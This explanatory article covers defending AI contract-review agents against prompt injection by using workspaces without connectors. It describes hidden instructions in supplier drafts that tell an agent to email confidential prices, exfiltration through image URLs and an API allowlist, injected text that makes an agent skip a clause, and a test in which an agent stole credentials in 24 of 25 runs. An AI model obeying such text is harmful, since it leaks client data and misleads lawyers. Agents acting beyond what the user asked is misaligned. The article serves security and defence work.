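# Quarantined workspaces without connectors for AI review of contracts and legal documents

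## What a quarantined workspace is and what it is meant to prevent

Companies and law firms use AI agents to read contracts, court filings and other confidential documents, many of them written by outsiders. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools. One way to protect the work is to use a quarantined workspace, which is a separate project, role or folder inside the organisation's AI account. There, the agent can access only chosen documents and has no connectors or outbound network access. A connector is a link that lets the agent read from or act in another service, such as email, cloud storage or an e-signature system. "Quarantined workspace" is a name for a practice, not a standard product name, and administrators build one from settings that each vendor names differently.

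Suppose a supplier sends a customer a draft services agreement, and the customer's legal department asks its AI agent for a routine check of the draft against the playbook, the organisation's written positions on contract clauses. The supplier, or someone with access to its files, has added a line to one of the schedules in white type on a white page. The line is an instruction for any AI agent reviewing the document to look up what the customer pays other suppliers for the same service and email the figures to a certain address.

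With email and file connectors, the agent can comply by searching the cloud storage, opening the competing contracts and emailing the prices, while the lawyer who asked for the review might see only a list of comments on the draft. An e-signature connector adds a different danger. *Claude for Legal Risk*, the security firm PromptArmor's analysis of a legal plugin for Anthropic's assistant Claude, describes how text that influences a signer's email address could send a document to the wrong party for a legally binding signature.

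In a quarantined workspace, the agent still reads the hidden line and may try to obey it. But the workspace doesn't contain the other suppliers' contracts, and the agent has no tool for sending mail. The line can still distort the agent's answer, for instance by steering its comments away from a bad clause.

The supplier's line is a prompt injection, which is text that someone places in content an agent reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. It is meant to cause exfiltration, which means sending confidential data to someone not entitled to it. Exfiltration needs an outbound path, which is any means by which data can leave the workspace, such as a network request, a search query, an image or link in a displayed answer, or a write action. A write action changes something in a service, for example by sending, editing or deleting, while a read action only fetches content. The draft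 is untrusted content, which is any text the agent reads that someone outside the organisation could have written. The term applies even if the supplier is honest.

Criminals already sell tools for making such documents. According to eSecurity Planet's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, the security company Proofpoint reported in July 2026 that sellers were advertising tools for producing malicious emails and PDF files, some from about $150 a month. These advertisements do not show that any particular law firm has been attacked, but they do mean that an attacker no longer needs much skill.

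### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The lawyer's request, the playbook and the supplier's draft all reach a language model as one run of text, with no inherent line between instructions to follow and material to analyse. A database can receive a command and a value separately, so the database engine never executes the value, even if a malicious user typed it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that language models cannot be protected in the same way because they only predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far.

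Developers label parts of that text as the user's message or a tool's output, and they train models to give the user's message more authority. But the labels are weak. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the source of a passage largely from how it sounds, so a sentence in a retrieved document that reads like a user's request can gain the authority of one.

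Malicious instructions are harder to filter out of contracts than out of most documents, because contracts consist largely of directions ("the Customer shall promptly provide...") and software cannot simply strip out whatever looks like a command. Attackers also don't have to write anything as crude as "ignore previous instructions". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, using plausible requests that also fool people. For example, a sentence about sending comparable agreements "for benchmarking purposes" would not look out of place in a pricing schedule. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endlessly many ways.

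Training still helps a good deal. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that on one prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on single attempts and around 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. How well these figures apply to a negotiation is uncertain. A counterparty sends several drafts, so it gets several tries, but it usually sees only the comments that come back, so it has less to adapt to than a tester does. The rate does not reach zero in either case, and Anthropic says that protection inside the model will never be fully effective.

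David C concludes that designers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Since nobody can rule out the confusion, the designer limits what the deputy can do with ordinary software controls that do not depend on the model's judgement. A quarantined workspace applies this to legal documents. Its designer assumes that the model will eventually follow an injected instruction, and removes in advance the tools needed to carry it out.

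### Which condition the workspace removes

According to *Use Claude Cowork safely*, Anthropic's guidance for its agent for general office work, a successful injection requires two conditions at once: Claude can read information from outside the user's trust boundary (the sources the user considers safe and under their control), and Claude can perform actions that could compromise the user. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, gives the same conditions for its workplace assistant in *AI and agent security in Amazon Quick*, but specifies that the action must be "consequential". Anthropic says only that attacks become more difficult if either condition is missing, and AWS says only that narrowing either one reduces exposure.

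An agent reviewing a contract has to read the supplier's draft, so only the other of the two conditions, its ability to take actions, can be limited. A quarantined workspace removes as many of the agent's possible actions as it can.

"Consequential action" covers more than sending mail. AWS includes web searches, because a search query sends part of the conversation to an outside provider. An agent that searches for a supplier's name together with the price under negotiation has disclosed both, even if the lawyer thinks of it as only a lookup. Read-only access therefore removes some outbound paths but not all of them.

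Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three ingredients that together let an attacker steal data in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025): access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Even a minimal contract review involves private data, since the playbook would reveal to the other side how far the customer will give way. It also involves untrusted content by definition. The workspace therefore has to block external communication. Holding only chosen documents also reduces the amount of private data at stake.

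Willison's version draws attention to outbound paths that people might not think of as tools, such as images. The injected instruction tells the model to include an image in its answer and to write the customer's prices into the image's web address. When the lawyer's screen loads the image, it sends the prices to the attacker's server as part of the request. A link works the same way if the lawyer clicks it. An administrator who switches off every connector but leaves remote images on therefore still leaves a way for data to get out.

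The trifecta concerns theft, but an agent can also do serious harm without sending anything outside. It could change a renewal date in the contract database or delete a signed amendment. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" builds on Willison's model and widens the last property to the ability to "change state or communicate externally". Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of the three properties within a session until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse injections. Quarantined contract review involves both untrustworthy input and private data, so the agent has to work without the ability to change or send anything.

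The words "within a session" matter because what an assistant remembers from one conversation can influence a later one. For this reason, AWS counts retained memory among the sources an agent reads. The separation therefore has to cover memory as well as tools. If the quarantined workspace shares its memory with the lawyer's everyday assistant, an instruction in Monday's draft might still affect the assistant on Thursday, when the connectors are back.

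A less drastic approach would keep the connectors and have a person approve each action. Anthropic tried this with Claude Code, its coding agent, and found that users approved roughly 93% of requests and became less attentive as they saw more of them. Those users were mostly developers, and a lawyer about to send a document for signature may well check more carefully. But someone reviewing forty routine file requests in an afternoon is in much the same position as the developers, and removing the connectors blocks those actions whether or not the reviewer is attentive.

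Removing connectors does not stop the model from mistaking text in a document for an instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways untrusted data leads to harm: the agent mistakes embedded text for the user's instruction, sensitive data flows into a tool call where it does not belong, or hostile content biases the agent's judgement without giving an order. In a workspace without tools, a mistaken instruction cannot trigger a tool call and sensitive data cannot flow into one, but hostile content can still bias the agent's judgement.

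### Isolating code, removing tools and limiting documents

Vendors often say that their agent runs in a sandbox, which buyers can easily mistake for quarantine. A sandbox is an isolated environment for the code an agent runs. For example, an agent asked for the expiry dates in two hundred leases may write a short program to extract them and run it in the sandbox. An administrator can often add an allowlist, a list of the only network addresses the sandbox may contact. These controls apply to code and do not by themselves limit connectors or other tools outside the sandbox.

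Anthropic writes that in Cowork, "isolation limits where Claude's code runs", not what Claude reads or does. The agent works in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers. That environment cannot reach the customer's own network and disappears when the session ends. But the agent can still use the access a user has granted to read email, browse the web and act in connected applications. The network settings also do not apply to web search, web fetch (which retrieves the contents of a page) or connectors that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking tools to models.

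Amazon Quick shows the same split. Code that the assistant writes in web chat runs without internet access, so AWS's *Outbound connections and data egress in Amazon Quick* does not count it as an outbound path. The paths it does list include web search, outside research providers, and connectors, which send conversational context and user requests to the connected service.

The supplier's hidden line shows why no single control is enough. If the organisation relies only on the sandbox, no program can post the prices to an outside server, but the agent can still send them through the email connector. If it removes the tools but lets staff load the entire contract archive into the workspace, one forgotten outbound path, such as a remote image, exposes every supplier's terms. If it restricts the documents to the draft and the playbook but keeps the email connector, the agent can't leak other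 suppliers' prices but can still send the playbook to the counterparty, which might be worse.

Limiting the documents also guards against leaks through the lawyer, who takes the agent's answer out of the workspace. AWS lists exports and downloads by users among its outbound paths, and pasting the agent's proposed wording into a reply to the supplier is similar. If an injected instruction had put a rival's price or the customer's fallback position into that wording, the lawyer would send it to the supplier, and no network setting would prevent this. Keeping the rival's contract out of the workspace protects the rival's price. The playbook containing the fallback position has to stay because the agent needs it, so the lawyer has to protect that information by reading the reply carefully before sending it.

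All of these controls are still needed when a connector has been approved. Anthropic observes that auditing a connector does not audit the data that comes through it, since a file connector can pass every security check and still deliver a document that contains an instruction.

### Whether an uploaded draft counts as trusted

All of this assumes that the organisation recognises the supplier's draft as outside content, and vendors' guidance conflicts on that point. AWS says that files an organisation's own users upload in chat are within the trust boundary, unlike results from the open internet. An administrator who followed this literally might conclude that, because one of the organisation's own paralegals uploaded the draft, the agent is reading nothing from outside and the email connector can stay on.

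By contrast, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests, warns that an uploaded file can contain a prompt injection and that this hidden instruction could cause an incorrect answer even with the setting on.

AWS's rule is reasonable for files that employees wrote themselves, which are probably what AWS has in mind. But the same guide lists chat uploads among the points where content "you did not author" can enter, and it defines the trust boundary by what the organisation considers safe and controls. A supplier's draft falls outside that boundary. Anthropic's examples of trusted sources (personal files and company communications) could also lead readers to trust a supplier's document by mistake, because a supplier's PDF in the customer's shared folder looks like any other company file.

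For contracts, a better test is who wrote the text. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attack as coming from a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, and a third party's text is the same text after a paralegal uploads it. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. No customer would let a supplier search its cloud storage or send mail from its accounts, so an agent reading the supplier's draft should not be able to do so either.

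An honest employee between the outsider and the model offers little protection. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work. One step was to read a file of login credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 runs. This case is harsher than an uploaded document because the instructions came in the user's own message, which a model has most reason to obey. But the employee, like the paralegal, passed on an outsider's text in good faith. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of reach, would have stopped the theft.

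By the same test, a contract on the customer's own template becomes untrusted content once the supplier returns it with changes, since anything might now be in the comments or annexes. Accompanying documents, such as insurance certificates and technical specifications, are also untrusted. PromptArmor singles these out because people tend to check them less closely than the contract itself.

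## Claude for Legal: what contract review needs from connectors

Anthropic released its first legal plugin in February 2026. A plugin is an installable package that bundles connectors with skills, which are written instructions for particular tasks. Anthropic publishes these instructions, so anyone can check which tasks involve searching other services and, in most cases, what the agent does when a service is missing. Readers can therefore tell fairly precisely what a legal team loses by moving its work into a quarantined workspace.

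PromptArmor uses "Claude for Legal" to mean the February plugin, which has nine skills for in-house legal teams, while Anthropic's "claude-for-legal" is a repository of 12 later plugins. Anthropic's May 2026 announcement, *Claude for the legal industry*, lists plugins for areas such as employment, litigation and mergers. LawNext's *Anthropic goes all in on legal* (2026) presents the later plugins as a step beyond the generic contract review of the February release.

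### The connectors behind the nine skills

PromptArmor lists eight default connectors for the February plugin: Gmail, Google Calendar, Slack, Microsoft 365, the file-storage services Box and Egnyte, the e-signature service DocuSign, and Atlassian's project-tracking tools. Anthropic's *Legal Productivity Plugin*, an older README for the same plugin, leaves out DocuSign and the two Google services. An administrator therefore has to check the installed version.

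The default list does not limit the agent either. According to PromptArmor, Claude can use any connector the organisation has enabled, whether or not the plugin includes it. An agent that screens a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) does not need email, but it can still reach Gmail if the organisation has enabled it. Someone therefore has to remove the connectors even when the task does not need them.

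### What each skill loses without connectors

PromptArmor marks NDA triage, compliance check and risk assessment as making no explicit use of connectors. Without connectors, the other six skills lose anything from an optional last step to most of the task.

| Skill | What still works without connectors | What the team loses |
|---|---|---|
| Contract review | Checking an uploaded or pasted draft against the playbook and proposing changes | Opening a contract from a link to another system; a suggested approval route |
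| NDA triage | Screening an uploaded or pasted NDA | Opening an NDA from a link to another system |
| Compliance check | Listing the rules and approvals that apply to a plan the user describes | Nothing the skill explicitly uses |
| Risk assessment | Rating a risk by severity and likelihood | Nothing the skill explicitly uses |
| Templated response | Drafting a reply from saved templates | Details held in other systems, which the user has to add |
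| Signature request | Running the pre-signature checklist and writing signing instructions | Sending the document for signature |
| Vendor check | Summarising the agreements someone uploads | The search for agreements across the company's systems |
| Briefing | Summarising the memos and policies someone uploads | The daily summary and the rapid search during an incident |
| Meeting briefing | Preparing from an uploaded agenda and documents | Calendar, email and chat history, and past dealings with the participants |

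Contract review loses the least of the six without connectors. In Anthropic's *review-contract*, the agent takes the draft and asks the lawyer which side the company is on, when the deal has to close and what concerns them most. It loads the playbook from a local file, reads the whole contract and compares each clause with the company's position. If the playbook sets a liability cap of 12 months' fees and the supplier's draft has six, the agent marks the clause yellow, meaning negotiable. It then proposes wording that restores the 12 months, adds a fallback in case the supplier refuses, and estimates how accepting the clause unchanged would affect the business. These steps need only the draft, the playbook and the lawyer's answers.

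Only the last step is written for a connector. If the company has connected its contract management system, the agent recommends an approval route. Otherwise, it skips the step. The skill doesn't include a search of earlier contracts, even when every connector is on.

Isolation does make more work for the person who prepares the workspace. If they forget the playbook, the agent offers to review the draft against general commercial standards. It has to label the result as generic, but the clause-by-clause comments will look much like those of a review against the playbook. The person also has to identify which other documents matter. If the supplier's draft is a work order under an older master agreement, the liability cap may be in the master agreement, and an agent that sees only the work order could report that the cap is missing. A connected agent might find the master agreement if the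 lawyer asked it to look, but in the isolated workspace the lawyer has to know about the agreement and upload it.

A connector may contribute little to contract review. In an example on Anthropic's product page, *Give Claude more*, a lawyer asks Claude to check a returned services agreement against the playbook. Claude opens the playbook from Google Drive, marks up four clauses and flags two that the playbook does not cover. The Drive connector saves the lawyer from attaching one file, but it also lets Claude reach other files the lawyer can open in Drive.

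At the other extreme, Anthropic's *vendor-check* directs the agent to search the contract management system, the customer database, six months of email, file storage and three months of chat. The agent then lists the agreements it found and marks any that seem to be missing. Without connectors, "not found" means very little. The agent has to name the systems it could not search, but a busy reader might still take "data processing agreement: not found" to mean that the company never signed one.

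A team could run vendor checks in a connected workspace and keep only contract review in quarantine, but this brings back some of the original danger. The vendor-check skill looks for negotiation emails, redlines (marked-up changes) and drafts, many of which the supplier wrote. If the draft with the hidden line is in a shared folder, the agent may open it during a vendor check, while it has access to email. The quarantine protects only the sessions inside it, so the team also has to keep drafts from outside parties out of the folders its connected agents search.

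Briefings have the same problem. The daily summary in Anthropic's *brief* covers counterparties' replies in active negotiations, and Anthropic's *meeting-briefing* draws on recent correspondence with the people attending. Isolation probably causes the most difficulty for the incident brief. After a data breach, the agent scans email, chat, contracts and insurance documents together, and EU data protection law may give the company only 72 hours to notify the regulator. Collecting this material by hand could take much of that time, so a team might reasonably keep some connectors for this task.

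Losing the e-signature connector does little harm and is arguably useful. Without it, the agent follows Anthropic's *signature-request* by completing the checklist and writing instructions that list each signer and their contact details. A person then sends the document, which adds a few minutes per contract but puts a human check just before a step that is hard to undo. The sender should take the email addresses from the company's own records, because an address in the agent's instructions may have come from the supplier's document.

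The remaining skills depend mostly on what the user provides. Anthropic's *legal-response* has the agent fill in configured templates for common inquiries, such as people's requests for copies of their personal data. Anthropic's *compliance-check* starts from the user's description of a plan, such as a referral programme with cash rewards. The skill needs no connectors, and it reads little that an attacker could have written unless the user pastes in outside material.

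### Unsafe actions and manipulated output

PromptArmor divides the possible harm from prompt injection in the plugin into two classes. In the first, the agent does something unsafe, such as leaking data or acting in a connected service. For instance, a vendor check reads from file storage and the customer database. If the agent can also write to a connected service, hidden text in one of the files could lead it to put privileged material where the attacker can see it. Without connectors, the agent can't retrieve that material from those sources or write it to a connected service.

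Some attacks in this class can still work without a connector. PromptArmor also describes hidden text that makes the agent show the lawyer a fake link or a false message from IT support. In its example the text arrives in an email, but an uploaded contract could contain it too. A lawyer may trust the link more because it appears in Claude's answer rather than in a stranger's email.

The second class is manipulated output, in which the agent leaks nothing but gives the lawyer bad advice. PromptArmor's example is a line in a contract or accompanying document telling the model that its redlines need not mention the limitation-of-liability clause because the clause is standard. The lawyer then receives a review that looks complete but omits a clause that could cost the company a great deal. This manipulation would not trigger a security alarm, and disconnecting services does not prevent it. Similar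 manipulation has come up in court disputes.

The danger is greatest in NDA triage, even though that skill loses almost nothing in quarantine. Under Anthropic's *triage-nda*, the agent rates an incoming NDA green, yellow or red, and a green NDA can be signed the same day without review by counsel. An NDA with a non-compete clause should be red, but if hidden text causes the model to rate it green, the company could sign a non-compete that none of its lawyers has read. The same file includes advice that qualified legal professionals should review all analysis, which is hard to reconcile with its routing rule. Following that rule saves the most time but removes the person most likely to notice the manipulation. For NDAs written by outsiders, it would be safer for someone with legal training to read even the green ones before signature.

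PromptArmor sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the plugin is risky. Its audit describes what attacks could do, but does not report observed losses or measure how often the attacks would succeed. However, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, also shares the general concern. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026) writes that for many organisations the most likely threat from agents is a data leak caused by someone connecting separate systems through a personal agent without enough oversight. He also counts third-party documents as untrusted content.

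PromptArmor advises firms to audit which connector actions can run without human approval and notes that they can remove individual connectors without disabling the plugin, but it does not tell them to remove every connector. Clinton recommends giving an agent only the capabilities it needs to complete the task. For the contract review skill, that means access to the draft, the playbook and any related agreements, with no connectors.

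### Why legal files carry more risk

Most people who send a company documents have little to gain from misleading its AI agent, but the other side in a negotiation or lawsuit has a direct interest in the outcome and can guess that an agent will read what it sends. Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry*, a deployment guide with the same title as the May announcement, cites a 2026 survey by FTI Consulting and Relativity in which 87% of general counsel said their teams used generative AI, up from 44% a year earlier. A supplier that hides an instruction in a draft leaves evidence in its own document. That probably deters most suppliers, but not an intruder who has gained access to a supplier's files.

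The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' professional duties of confidentiality to generative AI. It requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer enters client information into a self-learning tool, because the tool might later reveal that information to other people. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Anthropic states that it does not train models on inputs or outputs from Enterprise accounts, which addresses much of that concern but does not prevent prompt injection.

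The association's Model Rule 1.6, on which most US states base their own rules, covers that problem more directly. It requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised disclosure of client information. The official comment on the rule lists factors for judging what is reasonable, including how sensitive the information is, how likely disclosure would be without further safeguards, what the safeguards cost and how much they would hamper the lawyer's work. The rule does not mention connectors, but its factors suggest different answers for different skills. Removing connectors from contract review protects sensitive information and adds little burden, so a lawyer would find it hard to argue that the safeguard was too burdensome, though this would be much easier to argue for an incident brief.

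Attorney-client privilege is another reason for care. It lets a client withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from the other side in litigation. If such a communication reaches an outsider, the client may have to argue in court that the privilege survives, and courts often ask what precautions the client took. Even if the client wins that argument, the other side may already know what was in the communication.

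Anthropic argues for connectors on confidentiality grounds. Its deployment guide says that a connector queries the firm's document system directly, so nobody has to work from an uploaded copy. The connector signs in as the user and follows the firm's limits on matters and folders. This argument has some force, because uploaded copies can end up in the wrong project or remain after a matter has closed. The guide gives 30 days as the shortest retention window Enterprise customers can set for Claude.ai and Cowork. A firm that uses quarantined workspaces therefore needs a routine for deleting what it uploads.

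Access controls only determine which files a lawyer may open, and an agent connected under the lawyer's account still has that access when it obeys a hidden instruction. If a partner can open the files of two hundred clients, the agent can reach all of them while it reviews one supplier's draft.

One of the later plugins narrows this with a written rule. Under the rule in Anthropic's *vendor-agreement-review*, the model must never read another matter's files unless the cross-matter context setting is on. In-house teams do not get this separation by default. Even when it is active, it depends on the model following an instruction, which a prompt injection could override. A quarantined workspace does not contain the other matters' files.

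### How much connected search adds to a review

If connected search made contract reviews much better, a team might accept more risk to keep it. Anthropic's *Legal*, the product page for the February plugin, suggests connecting document, chat and project tools "for richer context", but does not measure how much difference this makes to reviews.

According to the deployment guide, Anthropic's legal team cut the time it spent on each privacy impact assessment, a report on how a project handles personal data, from about two hours to 30 minutes. The team had connected Claude to a Google Drive folder of earlier assessments and given it a skill with the house format. The saving combines the effects of the folder, the skill and the model's drafting, so it does not show how much the connector contributed. Because the connector drew on a single known folder, the team could probably have had most of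 the benefit by uploading the same assessments to a Project, a workspace that keeps its files between conversations.

The guide also reports that redlining time fell from hours to minutes per agreement. Claude compares contract versions and recommends language from the playbook, and a quarantined workspace can hold all of those documents. In another workflow, marketing staff paste drafts into a Project and Claude checks them against the legal team's past guidance. Turnaround fell from two or three days to 24 hours. Marketing copy is easier to check than a contract, and much of the gain may have come from shorter queues, but the first check did not need connected search. Anthropic reported all of these figures about its own product, and none comes from a comparison of reviews with and without connectors.

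The most common uses of AI in legal departments also need little searching. In the FTI Consulting and Relativity survey, the top two were summarisation (83%) and identifying contract clauses (63%), both of which can be done from the document alone.

Connected search is likely to help most when the answer lies outside the draft, as when a lawyer wants to know what the company accepted from this supplier last time or how courts have read a clause. Someone can upload last year's agreement, but up-to-date case law usually requires a search service. Some connectors in the May announcement do more than search. Definely, for example, gives Claude a tool for resolving a contract's defined terms and validating its cross-references, so Claude does not have to rely on its own reading. In quarantine, the lawyer would have to run such a check separately.

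The number of documents also affects whether a review needs a connector. Uploading one draft is quick, but buying a company can involve hundreds of agreements in a data room, the secure online store that the parties use for the deal. The Datasite connector lets Claude search a data room and invite users to it. If an agent with both abilities obeyed a hidden instruction in a document, it might give an outsider access to the whole deal. The team would want Claude to search the room but not invite users, which is a case for read-only access rather than full quarantine.

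A workspace that is too awkward to use can also make security worse. Clinton warns that when security teams refuse requests for agents, employees adopt them anyway, without monitoring and usually without a way to switch them off. A lawyer who has to upload forty documents by hand may paste them into a personal AI account instead.

A legal department could measure the value of connected search on its own closed negotiations. The agent would review each draft twice, once with only the draft and playbook and once with search switched on. Lawyers would then count the issues each review caught, missed or invented, without knowing which review had used search. The department would have to block the agent's access to the signed contracts, or the agent could copy the answers from them when search was on. The deployment guide suggests tracking how long the work takes and how often lawyers keep Claude's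 draft without much rewriting. Those measures are easier to collect, but they would not reveal a clause that both the agent and the lawyer had missed.

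## Claude Cowork: files leaked through an approved address

A workspace without connectors can still leak files. In January 2026, security researchers got Claude Cowork to send a user's confidential file to a stranger's account without using a connector. The file left through a web address that Anthropic had approved because it belonged to the company.

Cowork was then two days old and available as a research preview. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explains that its sandbox allowed outgoing traffic only to a short list of addresses, to protect users from this kind of theft. PromptArmor's original report, also titled *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, demonstrates how the protection failed. A user connects Cowork to a folder of property appraisals and loan estimates, uploads a document from the internet and asks for an analysis of the files. Claude obeys hidden text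 in the document and uploads a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account, without Cowork ever asking the user to approve anything. The estimate includes financial figures and partial social security numbers.

PromptArmor acted as both victim and attacker, and neither its report nor Anthropic's later account mentions a real theft. According to PromptArmor, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already found the flaw in Claude's ordinary chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the first discovery to October 2025, although it names Claude Code as the affected product. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* notes that Anthropic had boasted of building Cowork in a week and a half, and raises the question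 of whether security got enough attention. Haste may explain why Cowork was released with the flaw, but not how the flaw originated, since it existed before Cowork.

### Why the address check passed

Cowork needs Anthropic's API, the interface through which software uses Claude, so the allowlist had to include the API's address. Customers can also use the API to upload files to their own accounts. Each request includes a key that identifies the account, and the hidden text supplied the attacker's key.

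Outgoing traffic had to pass through a proxy, a program that inspects requests and decides which ones may leave. The proxy let the upload through because it was going to an approved address. It did not check whose account would receive the file, and anyone could open an account with the service at that address.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy that intercepts traffic to its API and passes only requests that carry the Cowork session's own token, a temporary credential that the product issues. A request with an attacker's key now fails even though its destination is approved. The proxy also blocks headers (extra fields in a request) that could make Anthropic's server fetch material from elsewhere.

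Anthropic put the new proxy inside the sandboxed environment because the company's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. On the server, the theft of the loan estimate looked like an ordinary upload by a paying customer with a valid key.

### What an allowlist entry permits

Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now describes an entry as a "capability grant", meaning that approving an address approves every function available there. Approving the API so that Claude could answer questions had also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account.

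A legal department could easily repeat this mistake. If an administrator approves a popular file-sharing site so that the agent can download a supplier's annexes, code in the sandbox may also be able to upload files there, including to an account the supplier controls, because the approval doesn't restrict the site to downloads. Before approving an address, the administrator would have to consider what an outsider with an account there could receive.

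The January repair does not help with such a site. Anthropic could check for a session token because it issues the tokens and runs the API. Someone would need to build an equivalent check for another company's service, and Anthropic's experience suggests that homemade security software is risky. The standard isolation components in its products held up, but the allowlist proxy it wrote itself failed.

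The sandbox does not need to contact any outside address to check a draft against a playbook, so a quarantined workspace can avoid the problem by leaving the allowlist empty. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Enterprise organisations have no network access unless an administrator enables it.

The choice of which documents Claude can see still matters if the network setting fails. PromptArmor's attack could take only files that Claude could see, and the user had connected a whole folder.

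### From the user's computer to Anthropic's cloud

Cowork has changed since the leak, so advice about it goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's engineering account from May 2026 describes a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system and files) on the user's computer. The user chose a folder to share with the virtual machine, and it could access almost nothing else. Administrators could also limit what Claude did to files in that folder, for instance by making the folder read-only.

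At first, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant it an exception. But Cowork stopped working entirely whenever the machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop, which talks to the user and chooses the next step, outside the machine and left only code execution inside. Anthropic thought this had a minimal effect on security because the machine still controlled the code's access to files and the network. That is a fair assessment for attacks like PromptArmor's, which relied on running code, but the machine now contains only one of the agent's tools.

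By November 2026, Anthropic's safety guidance for Cowork said that sessions run in the company's cloud. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* says that new tasks on the individual Pro, Max and Ultra plans moved to the cloud on 6 October 2026, and that users cannot switch back. Organisations can still choose, and Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* says that cloud sessions are on by default for Team plans and off by default for Enterprise plans. A large law firm may therefore still be using virtual machines on its lawyers' laptops, while a small firm on a Team plan probably isn't.

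In a cloud session, Anthropic's servers process any local file that Claude opens. A local session runs the code on the lawyer's computer, but some of the contract still leaves it because Cowork has to call Anthropic's API. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, cloud sessions share memory with ordinary chats, while local sessions do not use memory.

Cloud sessions also have a stronger network barrier in one respect, because all traffic leaving the sandbox passes through an external proxy that code inside cannot reconfigure or bypass. According to the architecture overview, this proxy allows only approved destinations, and the sandbox holds only session tokens that expire within hours. The overview does not mention a check on whose account a request uses, which was the check missing in January. An organisation that relies on cloud sessions should therefore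 ask Anthropic to confirm that the repair applies there too.

### What the network settings leave open

Web search, web fetch and connectors stay open even with an empty allowlist, because the network settings don't apply to them. The cloud design helps explain this. When Claude uses a connector, Anthropic's servers make the call, and the credentials for the connected service never enter the sandbox. Hostile code therefore can't steal them, but an email sent through a connector also never passes through the proxy that guards the sandbox.

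Web fetch can open only search results and addresses the user has shared, so an attacker would find it harder to make Claude open an invented address with a client's prices written into it. Web search has no comparable limit on what a query can contain.

Anthropic's help pages contradict each other on web fetch in local sessions. The architecture overview says the organisation's network settings govern it, while the guide for Team and Enterprise plans says they do not apply. Until Anthropic clarifies this, an administrator would be wise to assume the settings do not apply.

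Closing these paths requires changing several settings. Owners can turn off web search and Cowork's built-in browser in the organisation's capability settings, but the extension that lets Claude use Chrome has its own page, and connectors need separate restrictions. Changes to the network settings affect only new sessions. If a lawyer notices something odd in a draft and the administrator responds by closing the network, the session already reading the draft keeps its old access.

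### Approval prompts and automatic checks

Claude Code originally relied on supervision instead of confinement. The agent could read files freely but had to ask the user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Within weeks of launch, Anthropic noticed that users were paying less attention, which is better evidence of carelessness than the 93% approval rate. Most of a coding agent's requests are probably harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve those too.

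Anthropic responded with a sandbox in which Claude Code could write inside the project folder without asking but had no network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%. Anthropic does not report whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. Even so, the result suggests that isolation and human approval work better together than either does alone, because a sandbox that makes most actions harmless leaves people fewer decisions to get wrong.

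Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They watch the work and step in when it goes off course. This requires recognising a suspicious command, which Anthropic concluded it could not expect of Cowork's users. A lawyer may spot a bad indemnity clause at once but not know whether a line of code is copying a file or sending it away. PromptArmor quotes Willison making a similar objection to Anthropic's early advice to look out for suspicious actions. He thought it unfair to ask this of people who don't program.

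The January leak shows another weakness of approvals, which is that people can refuse an action only if the software prompts them about it. Cowork showed no prompt for the upload because its designers had treated it as safe, and the address check allowed it for the same reason.

A newer approach has a second model screen the agent's actions. In Claude Code's automatic mode, this check blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it misses about 17% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user asked. The 17% figure doesn't measure how well the check resists attackers, who can word an instruction to look like part of the job. Anthropic recommends using the check inside a sandbox, not in place of one.

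Cowork offers a similar mode, but its automatic check skips any connector tool the user has set to "always allow", unless the connector labels the tool as destructive. A tool that sends email might well lack that label, because sending an email destroys nothing. By default, Team and Enterprise plans reduce this danger by requiring members to approve, for each task, any connector tool that can write. An owner can change this setting.

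None of these checks works well when the user passes on the attacker's request. A deceived employee did this in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, and 24 of 25 runs ended in theft. Anthropic's model-level defences depend largely on what the user seems to want, and in this case the user appeared to want the action that led to the theft. A supplier could try the same trick on a customer's paralegal by including a ready-made prompt in a covering email "to help your AI tool summarise our terms".

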